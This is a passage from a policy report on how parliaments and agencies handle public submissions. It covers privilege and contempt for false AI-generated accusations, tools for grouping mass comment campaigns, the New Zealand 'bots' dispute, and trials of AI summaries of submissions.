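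The UK has no comparable general statutory definition, so its courts have worked out the limits case by case. In *Rivlin v Bilainkin*, someone repeated an allegedly defamatory statement to a member of parliament in defiance of an injunction. The court held that Article 9 did not protect the communication because it was not connected with any parliamentary proceeding. A submission answering a committee's public call for evidence has a far closer connection to such a proceeding.

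New Zealand's Parliamentary Privilege Act 2014 reversed a 2011 Supreme Court decision that parliament thought too narrow. The court had held that privilege did not cover an official's briefing to a minister for a parliamentary question. The Act's definition of proceedings is close to Australia's, but it also covers work done for business that is "reasonably apprehended" (reasonably expected) and forbids courts from asking whether a document was necessary. The Act also bars claims based on effective repetition, so a New Zealand nurse who told a reporter "every word" would be safer than an Australian one.

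The High Court judgment *Staples v Claims Resolution Services Limited* (Doogue, 2022) shows how the immunity can also affect a lawsuit over statements made outside parliament. Bryan Staples had won $350,000 in damages from Richard Freeman in an undefended case. Freeman had posted about Staples on Facebook and given material to the politician Winston Peters, who apparently used it in a speech to parliament. A television programme then reported the speech.

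The court recalled its judgment after Peters and the Attorney-General objected. Doogue held that Staples could not rely on the speech, even just to show that the allegations had reached more people. By the same reasoning, Hillview might recover damages for the people who read the nurse's Facebook post but not for the many more who read her submission on parliament's website.

### Contempt for false evidence

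A house of the Australian parliament can punish contempt, meaning improper interference with its work. The maximum penalty is six months in prison or a $5,000 fine for a person, and a $25,000 fine for a corporation. The UK parliament has also treated false evidence as contempt.

The Parliament of Australia's *Procedures to be observed by Senate Committees for the protection of witnesses* forbids evidence that a witness knows to be false or misleading in a material way, as well as evidence that the witness "does not believe on reasonable grounds to be true or substantially true". The second part could cover someone who sincerely believes a chatbot's accusation but has not opened any sources.

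However, other tests make a finding of contempt much less likely. Under the 1987 Act, conduct is contempt only if it amounts to, or is intended or likely to amount to, improper interference with a committee's work. Another Senate resolution reserves the contempt power for acts that substantially obstruct that work, and directs senators to consider whether the person acted knowingly and without a reasonable excuse.

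In *The truth, the half truth and nothing like the truth*, Ducker and Westgate (2019), both secretaries to parliamentary committees, examined how the two houses had applied these rules. They found that the Senate's Privileges Committee, which investigates alleged contempts, had dealt explicitly with false or misleading evidence in 16 reports. In ten of them it found no intention to mislead. By 2019 it had never found anyone in contempt for giving false evidence to a committee.

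The Privileges Committee stated in 1992 that people can commit contempt even when they act lawfully and in good faith. Ducker and Westgate found no sign that either house had applied this principle to false evidence. They concluded that, in practice, giving false evidence is contempt only if the witness intends to deceive the committee.

In 1991, Stephen Paddison of the State Bank of South Australia told a House committee that figures of $2.5 billion in non-performing loans and about $1 billion in losses were right to within ten per cent. He knew of an internal memo that projected $3.48 billion and $1.3 billion. He later apologised, explaining that the memo gave gross figures and he had been thinking of net ones. The House Privileges Committee found his answer ambiguous but accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone.

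Even repeatedly misleading a committee may not lead to further action. In 2018 a committee on electoral matters accused GetUp!, a campaign group, of giving it a distorted summary of a survey and holding back the full results for months. The Speaker of the House agreed that the group had been unhelpful and "at times misleading", but was not convinced that it had intended to interfere improperly. The committee had still been able to finish its work, so the Speaker declined to give the complaint priority.

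The grounds for finding Guthrie in contempt were weaker than in either of these cases. There is no evidence that he knew Bard's claims were false, and he apologised and helped to correct them. Ducker and Westgate found that parliament is unlikely to hold someone in contempt once they have corrected the record. A careless chatbot user who responds promptly to a complaint therefore has little reason to fear punishment.

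The risk rises if the user has received a warning. If committee staff write to tell the nurse that they can't find the inspection report, and she cites it again at a hearing without looking for it, she will find it harder to claim that she had reasonable grounds to believe it existed. Staff who keep copies of such letters will have better evidence of what a witness knew.

Asking submitters to swear that their claims are true would achieve little. The Senate's practice manual calls a statutory declaration made for a committee "an empty gesture", because privilege prevents anyone from prosecuting the writer for a false one. New penalties for false AI content, which some people proposed in 2026, would face the same obstacle.

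Section 12 of the Act makes it an offence for anyone, including an employer, to penalise a person for giving evidence to a committee, and contains no exception for evidence that turns out to be wrong. A university that disciplined an academic for careless use of a chatbot in a submission might therefore be breaking the law. In *Parliamentary Privilege and the common law of Parliament*, Walker (2018) describes an earlier case in which a university suspended an academic, Dr de Maria, over documents that had reached the Senate, and the Senate's Privileges Committee advised that the suspension was contempt.

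### What a committee can do before publication

A committee can keep an accusation off its website without exposing the writer to a lawsuit, because the writer's immunity doesn't depend on publication. The committee can also act after publication, though with less effect. The table compares the main options.

| Choice | Effect on the record | Effect on the person accused |
|---|---|---|
| **Before publication** | | |
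| Hold back the submission | The public can't see the evidence | Avoids public harm, but may never learn of the accusation |
| Redact the accusation | The rest stays available, with a visible gap | Avoids most harm if the remaining text doesn't identify them |
| Invite a reply first | The accusation and reply can appear together | Can point out errors before anyone else reads them |
| Accept it as correspondence | Members can consider it without publishing it | Avoids public harm, but the claim may still influence members |
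| **After publication** | | |
| Remove the submission | Leaves a gap that may hide the committee's own error | Fewer new readers, but copies remain elsewhere |
| Replace it | Readers get a correct version and can see that there was an earlier one | The official text no longer accuses them, if the old version is offline |
| Annotate it | Preserves the original and explains what was wrong | Readers see the accusation and correction together |
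| Publish a reply | Preserves both accounts | Can answer publicly, but readers may not know whom to believe |

Inviting a reply before publication would probably have prevented most of the damage in 2023. Deloitte knows which companies it audits, and could have corrected the claims about Westpac and Patisserie Valerie faster than any secretariat. Inviting a reply takes the committee little more than an email and some time.

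Senate committees already have to let a person or organisation see and respond to evidence that reflects adversely on them, if the committee keeps it on the record. The Senate's manual advises committees to notify them immediately before publishing such a submission. House of Representatives committees "may" offer a chance to respond but do not have to. The Senate wrote its rules for its own committees, and the Bard submissions went to a joint committee.

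Only serious accusations qualify, such as claims of corruption, deception or negligence that would usually succeed in a defamation action. Criticism of someone's argument does not qualify. The claim that KPMG took part in wage theft clearly meets this standard, but the claim that Deloitte audited Westpac might not by itself. Staff who follow the rule strictly could therefore miss a false statement that looks harmless alone but becomes damaging next to an account of a scandal.

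People who receive a notice can reply in writing but have no automatic right to a hearing. Heather Watson used this kind of procedure in a 2023 New South Wales inquiry after Guthrie and three colleagues criticised her. In *Response to AQON* (Watson, 2023), she told the committee that their evidence described her and her work inaccurately. Nothing suggests that AI was involved in that dispute.

Notifying the accused of a claim may reveal who made it. If only three nurses worked the night shift at Hillview, the care home may guess who wrote the submission even if the committee removes her name. When a witness has given evidence in private, a Senate committee discloses only the accusation and as much context as the accused needs to answer it. It could do the same for a written submission. It should also set a short deadline for replies, or a company could delay publication by promising a reply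 and never sending it.

Redaction works best when the false or unproven passage is a small part of a useful document. The committee could have published the academics' proposals for regulating auditors and left out the case studies. Redaction works poorly when the submission's only purpose is to make the accusation, because almost nothing would be left to publish.

If a submission is irrelevant to the inquiry, a Senate committee can return it or keep it without considering it. If it alleges a crime, the committee can invite the writer to go to the police instead. The 2024 inquiry into AI also told people it might consider the issues raised in a large volume of correspondence without publishing all of it as submissions. Not publishing an allegation spares the accused from publicity, but members may still remember it, and the accused can't correct it if they haven't seen it.

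A committee may also keep evidence confidential, and publishing it without permission is an offence. However, the House of Representatives' manual warns that a report based on confidential evidence may reach conclusions that look unjustified to readers who can't see the evidence. A committee would therefore have more reason to check an accusation it relies on but keeps confidential than one it publishes with a reply.

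### Correcting a published submission

Senate committees are very reluctant to delete anything from transcripts of evidence, because they want the record to be complete and accurate. They sometimes keep irrelevant attacks on other people, since these may show how responsible and credible a witness is. The same reasoning applies to a submission with false AI-generated content. If a committee simply removes it, nobody can tell later whether the committee relied on it, or whether its authors had made similar mistakes before.

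KPMG withdrew its AI report with the false citations after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said its claims about them were untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. KPMG was responsible for its own text and could take it down, but a parliamentary committee also has to preserve a record of the evidence its members saw.

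In 2023, the joint committee listed both the revised and superseded submissions, which was better than simply removing the superseded ones because readers could see that something had changed and find out why from the replies. But readers can't tell from the list which claims were false, and a published reply doesn't show that a submission was wrong. For example, the list includes 16 replies to the Treasury's submission to the same inquiry, from consultancies, academics and professional bodies.

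A short note on the first page of the old submission would help. It could say when the authors withdrew the case studies about KPMG and Deloitte, and link to the revised version and the firms' letters. The note has to be in the document because people often reach a PDF through a search engine and never see the committee's list. Staff could also black out the false allegations in the public copy and keep an intact copy in the committee's files, which would reduce the harm to the firms without destroying the evidence.

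Existing correction procedures mostly deal with less serious problems. Senate witnesses can correct transcription errors and send additional material. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights asks witnesses to send transcript corrections within 14 days. Someone falsely accused in a written submission may not find out for months, so a deadline this short would be unsuitable.

Corrections can arrive after the inquiry has ended. The Senate's manual allows committees to present late replies to the Senate, but this does not change a report that has already repeated the accusation. The committee, or the Senate if the committee no longer exists, would also need to attach a correction to the report. Newspapers, campaign groups and readers would still have the copies they had already made.

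### Should the immunity remain?

The argument for immunity is strongest when the accusation is true. Suppose the nurse saw Hillview's staff alter medication records. If Hillview could sue, she might have to spend her savings proving what she saw, and might keep quiet even though she would probably win. A committee investigating the care industry would then hear mainly from companies that can afford lawyers. The consultancy inquiry had a similar imbalance, since its subjects were four of the largest professional firms in the world and some of their critics were individual academics.

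A weaker immunity might still protect honest people. In *R v Grassby*, a 1991 criminal defamation case that Doogue discusses, the Supreme Court of New South Wales considered what protection to give someone who had handed a politician a defamatory document to read out in parliament. The court thought that qualified privilege, which people lose if they act from malice, was enough for such informants. It reasoned that absolute immunity would protect "any vicious character assassin" who could find a politician to read out lies. It called the fear that sources would stop giving politicians information "wholly unreal".

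That was a judge's prediction about informants, not a measurement of what happens when they lose immunity. The case also concerned someone who approached a politician, whereas a committee invites the public to write in, which gives parliament a stronger obligation to protect those who do. A nurse with qualified privilege could still face a trial about her motives, and that prospect might keep her silent.

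The people who can't sue also have a strong case. Deloitte and KPMG have lawyers who read parliamentary submissions, and newspapers reported their denials. If a chatbot falsely accuses a care home manager of abuse, she might learn about it only when a job application fails. She couldn't claim damages, and the person who sent the accusation would almost certainly not be found in contempt.

Some people may also exploit the immunity deliberately. OCCRP's *Claims About Short-Seller Made in UK Parliament Trace Back to Private Intelligence* describes how Steward Health Care, which has since gone bankrupt, paid British private intelligence firms millions for campaigns against its critics. Claims about one critic, an investor who bets on share prices falling, were made in parliament. A chatbot would make such a campaign cheaper.

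Parliament could reduce the harm by removing immunity only from people who failed to take reasonable care, such as someone who copied an accusation from Bard without checking it. But a court would have to examine how each writer prepared their submission, so honest witnesses would again face the cost of a lawsuit. Removing immunity only from AI-written submissions would be worse, because a migrant who used a chatbot to translate a true account could be sued, while someone who wrote a lie without AI would remain immune.

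A better compromise would be to keep the immunity but be stricter about publication. The nurse could tell the committee about Hillview without fear of a lawsuit, and Hillview could answer before the public read her accusation. If the committee doesn't have time to hear Hillview's answer, it should delay publishing the accusation until it does, because the manager has no other way to stop a false claim from reaching her next employer.

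## Grouping and weighing mass campaigns

A large campaign may send in thousands of submissions that make the same argument. Staff can no longer rely on reading one copy and counting the rest, because a language model can word each submission differently. Decision-makers also have to decide how much weight to give the number of people who made the same point.

### One answer to a thousand copies

US agencies must respond to comments that raise significant issues. *Adoption of Recommendations* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2021) cites a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, on this duty. The number of responses an agency must give therefore depends on the number of significant issues raised, not the number of comments submitted.

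Suppose a thousand people send the EPA the same letter, arguing that the limit on sterilising gas would close the only plant in their region. The EPA has to answer that argument only once. Now suppose one of them adds that the plant sterilises feeding tubes for premature babies and that no other plant has the equipment. This is a new issue, and a court could overturn the rule if the EPA ignored it. The other 999 letters require no further answers, but they make the added sentence easier to miss.

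### Recommendation 2021-1

The Administrative Conference is a federal body that studies how agencies work and suggests improvements. It adopted Recommendation 2021-1 in June 2021, about six weeks after the New York Attorney General's report on the net neutrality comments. Agencies don't have to follow the recommendation.

| Kind of comment | Definition | Main advice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Comments that members of the public send in large volumes, including organised copies | Group copies with software; accept one comment with many signatures; if only one copy goes online, still include the others in the total |
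| Computer-generated | Software, not a person, produced the substantive content | Flag these comments or store them separately where feasible; say in the final rule if the agency relied on any |
| Falsely attributed | The person named did not submit the comment | Let that person ask for its removal or anonymity, even after the deadline; post an anonymous version if the agency relied on it |

The Conference also advises agencies to explain what kinds of comments help them and to put specific questions in the notice of a proposed rule. This takes almost no effort and might persuade some campaign organisers to ask their supporters for facts.

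While the Conference was still drafting, Free Press, a group that campaigns on media policy, warned in a statement that agencies must not treat comments from the general public like fraudulent ones. In the final text, the Conference denies that widespread participation is a problem and says that the three kinds of comment need different treatment.

The Conference defined a computer-generated comment before ChatGPT, when the obvious case was a program that invented comments and filed them itself, and the definition is now hard to apply. It is unclear whether it covers letters from the union's bus passengers, who supply the facts about their own routes and approve what a model writes. If "substantive content" means the facts and opinions, their letters fall outside the definition. An agency that flagged everything an AI detector picked up would still count them as computer-generated, along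 with comments from people who had only asked a chatbot to fix their grammar.

### How grouping software works

Some US agencies use de-duplication software, which finds copies and near-copies. A common method converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation, and lists every run of three words in each submission. For example, "Please keep the evening bus" becomes "please keep the", "keep the evening" and "the evening bus".

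To compare two letters, the program divides the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of sequences, this overlap is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. It ranges from 0% for letters that share no sequences to 100% for letters with identical sets. The program links every pair whose overlap is above a chosen threshold and treats linked letters as a group.

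Suppose the bus inquiry receives four short letters, A to D. B copies A but adds two words, while C and D are paraphrases of A that a chatbot could produce in a second.

| Letter | Text | Sequences | Shared with A | Overlap with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Please keep the evening bus because nurses need it to get home safely. | 11 | – | – |
| B | Please keep the evening bus because nurses need it to get home safely at night. | 13 | 11 | 85% |
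| C | Hospital staff finish late and rely on this service, so don't cut it. | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| D | Cancelling the late route would leave ward nurses with no way back after work. | 12 | 0 | 0% |

A and B share 11 of 13 distinct sequences, so a threshold of 50% groups them together. C and D share no sequences with A, B or each other. The program therefore reports three groups for one argument, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help. Comparing single words wouldn't help either, since A and C have only the word "it" in common. Longer paraphrases would share a few stock phrases, but not nearly enough to reach the threshold.

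With 20,000 letters there are about 200 million pairs to compare, so programs usually compare a small sample of sequences from each letter first and skip the pairs that look unrelated.

Word overlap can also group letters that staff should read separately. Suppose a passenger copies a 200-word template and adds 20 words at the end about a broken ramp that keeps wheelchair users off her bus. Her letter has 218 sequences and shares 198 with the template, an overlap of 91%. Staff who read only the template will miss the ramp. A letter that changed "support" to "oppose" in the middle of the same template would have an overlap of 97%.

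The remedy is to have the program show staff the words that differ from the template. The Administrative Conference suggests that agencies could similarly post only the non-identical content in public dockets.

### Comparing letters by meaning

Newer software can group paraphrases by comparing their meaning. An embedding model, which is related to the language models behind chatbots, turns each letter into a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software then measures the angle between two lists, and a smaller angle means a closer match. Letters A, C and D would probably get similar lists, because people use "bus", "service" and "route" in similar contexts.

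The same method can merge different views. Suppose a fifth passenger writes, "The evening bus leaves ten minutes before nurses finish, so please run it later." This letter's numbers will be close to A's because both letters concern the same bus, nurses and journey home. But the fifth passenger is asking for a new timetable, which may be the cheapest remedy anyone offers the inquiry. If the program scored A and C at 0.80 and A and this letter at 0.85, no threshold could group the first pair and separate the second. The scores are invented, but staff should expect this sort of result because the model measures overall similarity, while the inquiry needs to identify one particular difference. Letters for and against the evening bus may also be close together because they share a subject.

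Staff could use word overlap to remove the real copies, then sort the remaining letters into piles by meaning. They would still have to read many letters from each pile, including those least like the others. A language model could summarise each pile, but it might leave out the timetable request as easily as the grouping did.

The two methods also provide different evidence about where letters came from. Two people almost never write the same 200 words by chance, so shared wording points to a common source. But people with the same problem, such as nurses who miss the same bus, will make the same complaint without an organiser, so letters can share a meaning without sharing a source. Once campaigns use language models to vary their letters, staff can't tell from the text whether similar letters came from a campaign or were written independently. They have to ask the organisers or look at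 how the letters arrived, as with the South Coast emails, which came through one company's platform.

### AI-written comments at the Internal Revenue Service

In *Tax Regulations* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Treasury and its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), handle public comments. IRS officials said people had used AI to comment on a proposed rule about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. They complained that AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point.

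The digital assets rule, proposed in August 2023, has 44,821 comments on Regulations.gov. GAO confirmed that some commenters reported using AI but did not estimate how many. Other commenters complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own. A rule on tax credits for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments later that year, but officials blamed ordinary templates from interest groups.

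These were unusual cases. GAO also picked ten proposed tax rules at random, and half of them had 11 comments or fewer. Nine of the ten had 129 or fewer, and the other, a rule on religious exemptions from health coverage, had 11,050.

The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates, but it was bought for lawsuits, and officials had used it on only about five proposed rules. They said uploading the comments and setting up accounts took so long that reading by hand was sometimes quicker. The software helped with the digital assets comments, though a tool that finds near-duplicates would leave many reworded comments ungrouped. In January 2026 the agency had no way to identify comments written with AI.

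An agency may not need an AI detector to meet its legal duty. IRS officials told GAO that the number of comments doesn't change their obligations and that they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI generated them, so a detector would not have reduced the amount they had to read.

GAO recommended that the IRS write policies for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury disagreed, saying its existing guidelines drew on extensive experience and were deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO replied that the IRS handbook contains no specific guidance on the subject.

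The Treasury has some evidence for its position, since officials said that neither flood of comments had substantially delayed a rule. But they also said they had enough staff "at the time", which does little to prepare the agency for a larger flood or a smaller staff. A short policy would take little effort to write and could cover when to use the software, who looks for new points among near-copies, and how the agency reports the total.

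### The New Zealand "bots" dispute

David Seymour, New Zealand's Minister for Regulation and leader of the ACT Party, proposed the Regulatory Standards Bill. It set out principles for good lawmaking, emphasising property rights, and provided for a board to check laws against those principles. Opponents objected that it left out the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown, and would favour private interests.

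The Ministry for Regulation first consulted on a discussion document, from November 2024 to January 2025, and received 22,821 submissions. It used a language model to sort them by position and checked a sample by hand. Its briefing *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025) reports that 20,108 (88%) opposed the proposal, 76 supported it at least partly, and 2,637 took no clear position.

In an interview published in early June 2025, Seymour dismissed these figures as meaningless. He said that 99.5% of the submissions existed because "somebody figured out how to make a bot make fake submissions". RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025) reported that, when asked for evidence, he said "we've looked at them". In a later written statement, he said he had meant "online campaigns" that produce "non-representative samples".

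These are very different claims. A minister can ignore objections made up by a bot because nobody holds those views, but objections people sent through a campaign website are the views of real people, who may not be typical of the country. The second claim is almost certainly true of any large campaign, and Seymour could have made it from the start. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) said in answer to an information request about bots that his officials had told him in a briefing that many submissions relied wholly or largely on shared templates.

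The 99.5% figure also conflicts with the ministry's own work. It would leave only about 115 genuine submissions, but officials had analysed 939 by hand, including 457 from organisations, iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and sub-tribes). They had already set aside another 605 long or organisational submissions that reused someone else's text.

The ministry's deputy chief executive would not address the claim directly. Andrew Geddis, a law professor at the University of Otago, told RNZ that officials would have reported it to Seymour if software had been filling in forms without people, and that there was no such report. This doesn't prove that every submission was genuine, because the ministry was summarising opinions, not investigating fraud. But nobody in New Zealand reported that someone had used their name, as people did in Washington State.

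The clerk of the parliament, David Wilson, could not comment on the January consultation because the ministry had run it. Another controversial proposal, the Treaty Principles Bill, had drawn more than 300,000 submissions and similar allegations, but Wilson's cybersecurity staff were not aware of any submissions made by bots.

Two days later, in RNZ's *The David Seymour 'bots' debate* (2025), Wilson also defended templates, saying that people used to send in photocopied forms and "there's nothing wrong with doing that". Committee staff would probably group identical submissions and treat them as one, but tell members how many there were and what they contained.

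Submitters find it hard to answer an unproved charge of automation. A woman who spent five minutes on a campaign website can say that she is real, but she can't show that the other 20,000 are. The charge is also easy to make, because similar wording looks like evidence of software to anyone who doesn't know that a template produces the same result. Kassie Hartendorp, who runs the campaigning platform ActionStation, said its tools help people who have never made a submission before or have little time. Her organisation has an interest in defending its tools, but the people she describes also stand to gain from AI drafting.

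### The 1,317 substantive submissions

When Seymour gave the interview, the bill itself was before a select committee, which was taking submissions until 23 June. The committee received far more submissions than the ministry had. Te Ao Māori News' *Select committee backs contentious Regulatory Standards Bill despite overwhelming opposition* (2025) gives the committee's totals as 156,882 opposed (98.7%), 1,191 in support and 927 neutral or unclear.

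Consultants working for the ministry classed about 1,317 of these submissions (0.8%) as "substantive". The substantive ones commented in detail on particular clauses, made comprehensive points, discussed nuances or raised new perspectives, according to the Office of the Minister for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), a paper for Cabinet. Seymour told Cabinet that officials and consultants had read all the submissions.

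Treating the other 158,000 or so submissions as fake would repeat the mistake about bots. The consultants were judging content, and by their definition a real person's "please withdraw this bill" is not substantive. The detailed submissions did not come from a different political camp either. In July, when the consultants had found about 750 of them, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) told Seymour that most people who suggested improvements still thought the bill should not go ahead.

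The Ministry for Regulation later released the names of the 1,317 submitters. Well over half are individuals, and the rest include the Chief Ombudsman, city councils, many iwi, the supermarket chain Woolworths and the Velvet Worm Fan Club. The list also includes Greenpeace, ActionStation and the Taxpayers' Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. All three have run campaigns, so a campaign group's own submission could count as substantive while the template submissions from thousands of its supporters did not.

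By October, Seymour was instead saying that many opponents had gone to a website like Greenpeace's, clicked on statements that were "completely factually untrue" and sent in the resulting printout. He was at least treating them as real people, and anyone can check his claim by comparing the statements on the website with the bill.

### Whether campaigns change decisions

Professor Steve Balla and several colleagues have studied mass campaigns on EPA rules. They found that the agency was less likely to make the changes that campaigns asked for than those in more technical comments. This may be partly because a campaign usually asks an agency to drop a rule or make it much stricter, while an engineer may ask for a new definition in one paragraph, which is far easier to grant.

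The New Zealand bill followed the same pattern. Seymour proposed 11 changes in response to submissions. He agreed to broaden a clause about chief executives after the External Reporting Board, which sets accounting standards, pointed out that it did not fit organisations whose boards make the rules. He also narrowed a principle about property to cover only severe impairment. But he rejected most suggestions, including a principle on the Treaty of Waitangi, one of the opponents' main demands. The committee recommended that the bill proceed, and it reached its second reading in November 2025.

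The number of comments may have more influence outside the body that receives them. The IRS issued its final rule on digital assets in 2024 despite the tens of thousands of comments. In March 2025 Congress passed a resolution disapproving the rule, which then lost its legal force. GAO does not link the comments to the resolution, and the industry had other ways to reach Congress. Still, an official who took the volume of comments as a sign of political trouble would have been right.

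### What the numbers should count for

The Administrative Conference deliberately took no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments. Three of its senior fellows attached statements, and two of them disagreed sharply.

Richard Pierce, a professor of administrative law, argued that agencies should ignore the number of comments they receive. He believed that all three problems the Conference was trying to manage came from the belief that rulemaking is a vote. Net neutrality is his best example, since fake comments can't sway an agency that ignores totals. Another fellow, Randolph May, who had taken part in that proceeding, described a practical problem that ignoring totals doesn't solve. The volume of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for comments with useful information.

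Pierce's rule works less well when an agency needs to know what people will put up with. Nina Mendelson, the legal scholar who sees a place for mass comments, gave the example of the Coast Guard, which set up live-fire weapons practice zones on the Great Lakes in the early 2000s. The agency thought the zones were justified and carried little risk, but eventually abandoned them. Mendelson argued that it would have detected strong public resistance if it had seriously asked for comments. Many rules involve values as well as facts, though she accepts that public affection for a species has no bearing on whether it is endangered.

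She would treat a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag" that prompts an agency to investigate, for example by talking to the communities concerned. In the South Coast case, the agency would have found out who was behind the 20,000 emails and what residents thought before giving them any weight. A lobbyist can easily trigger a needless investigation, but this wastes some staff time rather than leading to a bad rule. The approach depends on the agency having time to investigate before the vote.

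Mendelson also compared template users with companies that hire lawyers to write their comments. Everyone accepts that those comments express the companies' views, and she thinks a person who adopts a group's wording deserves the same treatment. The same reasoning seems to apply if a language model wrote the group's wording, provided the person read it and agreed.

In *Two suggestions for handling a deluge of submissions*, Bryce Wilkinson (2025), who writes for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, defends the New Zealand bill and calls the submissions "whipped up". But he says committees should not discount people because they were misinformed or part of a campaign. He argues that committees should weigh the reasons people give, and that anyone who wants to measure public opinion should commission a random survey.

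He is right that 98.7% is not an estimate of how many New Zealanders opposed the bill. The Labour MP Duncan Webb ignored this problem at the second reading. According to RNZ's *Regulatory Standards Bill back in the House* (2025), he told parliament, correctly, that 0.7% of submitters supported the bill, then added that it was hard to find one "which fewer people are in favour of". The submissions can't show that. They do give a rough minimum of 157,000 opponents, or 3% of the population, if each submission came from a different person. A survey would give a much better estimate of the percentage, but many respondents would be hearing about the bill for the first time, and probably none would notice a badly drafted clause about chief executives.

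Webb and Jordan Williams of the Taxpayers' Union, who usually disagree about politics, both look for signs of individual effort. Williams is suspicious of online tools that don't let people change the text, because they work like petitions, but he thinks treating similar submissions as identical is undemocratic. Webb told RNZ that nobody needs to read 500 identical submissions, but that 500 postcards, each with three handwritten sentences, contain 500 people's thoughts.

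This test was sensible when writing three sentences took some effort. A language model can now add three personal-sounding sentences to every letter, including details that no supporter supplied. The union could avoid this problem by sending the inquiry one copy of its argument, with a list of its 6,000 passengers and their answers in their own words. Staff could then read one argument and search the answers for details such as the broken ramp.

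The union would have little reason to do so if its list counted as one submission. In its first consultation, New Zealand's ministry counted a submission with several signatures as one, so a petition from 500 people would have added one to the total, while 500 template emails from different people would have added 500. The Administrative Conference encourages joint comments but doesn't say how to count the signatures. A body that wants fewer copies should report the number of signatures next to the number of submissions.

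Former prime minister Geoffrey Palmer told MPs in November 2025 that submissions were "overwhelming" them and that they should be able to hear only the evidence they think will help them most, RNZ (2025) reported. Judging by the 1,317 submissions, many of them under individuals' names, this could work without shutting out ordinary people. In this case, however, the selection was made by a ministry and its consultants, working for the minister whose bill most of the submitters opposed. The committee should approve the selection criteria before staff start reading, and publish the list without waiting for a request.

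## Using AI to read and summarise submissions

Every submission has to be read before a committee can tell which ones deserve a hearing. David Wilson, the clerk of New Zealand's parliament, thinks people may soon be unable to read them all in a reasonable time if bills keep attracting hundreds of thousands of submissions, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025). Eddie Clark, who teaches public law at Victoria University of Wellington, disagrees. He points out that staff handled more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill without AI, and blames the current difficulty on a lack of time and money.

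The number of comments US agencies receive has grown similarly. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments on proposed rules that agencies published on Regulations.gov. The average rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few proposals with very large responses account for much of the total.

### Four tasks and their checks

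A receiving body can use a language model for several tasks, each of which tends to produce its own kind of error. The examples in the table come from the imaginary bus inquiry.

| Task | Example | Likely error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by topic | Put a letter under "safety" and "timetables" | Forces an unusual point into the nearest topic | Two people code a sample without seeing the model's answers |
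| Record support or opposition | Mark a letter as against the cuts | Misreads sarcasm or conditional support | Read every letter in the smallest category |
| Extract proposals | List "run the last bus later" | Misses a proposal or adds one | Attach the exact quotation and page number |
| Summarise | Write two paragraphs on what nurses want | Omits a point or presents a claim as fact | Link each sentence to the submissions behind it |

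In double coding, two people label the same letters separately. Suppose they disagree on 40 letters out of 200. A model that disagrees with each of them on about 45 is then doing nearly as well as a colleague would. If the two people then agree on a label for each letter and find that the model got 30 of the 200 wrong, its true error rate is probably between 10% and 21%.

A sample like this will probably miss rare points. If three letters in 20,000 mention a broken wheelchair ramp, a random sample of 200 has only a 3% chance of including one. US agencies have to answer significant points however few people make them, so staff also need to read the letters that the model couldn't place in a group and those least like the rest of their group.

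Small categories also need extra care because a low error rate in a large category can greatly inflate their counts. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation used a model to sort submissions on its regulatory standards proposal, and reported 20,108 opponents and 76 supporters. Misreading just 0.3% of the opponents as supporters would have added about 60 people to the 76, but hardly changed the headline figure of 88% opposed.

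Quotations are easier to check because a program can quickly confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the submission, which catches invented quotations. A person still has to decide whether the model interpreted the sentence correctly.

### The Australian securities regulator's trial

The best-known test of AI summaries is a five-week trial that Amazon Web Services ran in January and February 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. The trial used submissions to the joint committee's consultancy inquiry, which had published Bard's false claims about KPMG and Deloitte.

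After comparing several models, Amazon chose Llama2-70B, which Meta had released in 2023. Amazon asked the model to summarise each submission's comments about ASIC, recommendations and any calls for more regulation, with page references. Ten ASIC staff did the same task from similar instructions, according to a Crikey report reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. That report puts the number of submissions at five, but FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that Graham Jefferson, ASIC's digital lead, told a Senate committee there were around 50. The figures may refer to different stages of the trial.

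Five other employees then scored the summaries without knowing that a machine had produced some of them. The human summaries got 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the model's got 35 (47%), according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The human summaries scored higher on every criterion, and much higher on finding references to ASIC in a long document. The assessors complained that the model's summaries were wordy, missed key points, included incorrect information and "made strange choices about what to highlight". Some thought that checking the summaries would take more work than using them saved.

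ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told senators that the output was "bland" but not misleading. Amazon's draft report, however, acknowledged that some summaries contained misleading information. ASIC decided not to use the technique.

The testers had spent only one week improving the model and its instructions, and Amazon noted that better models had come out during the trial. Llama 2 could also read only about 3,000 words at a time, so it was poorly suited to finding scattered references in long documents. Current models can read a whole book at once. The 47% score doesn't show how a model would perform in late 2026, but the blind comparison is still worth copying. It wasn't perfectly blind, because when the five assessors were told about the AI, three said they had already suspected it.

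### Consult

The UK government's Incubator for AI, which builds software for the civil service, has developed Consult, a tool for sorting answers to public consultations. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested it on a live consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded.

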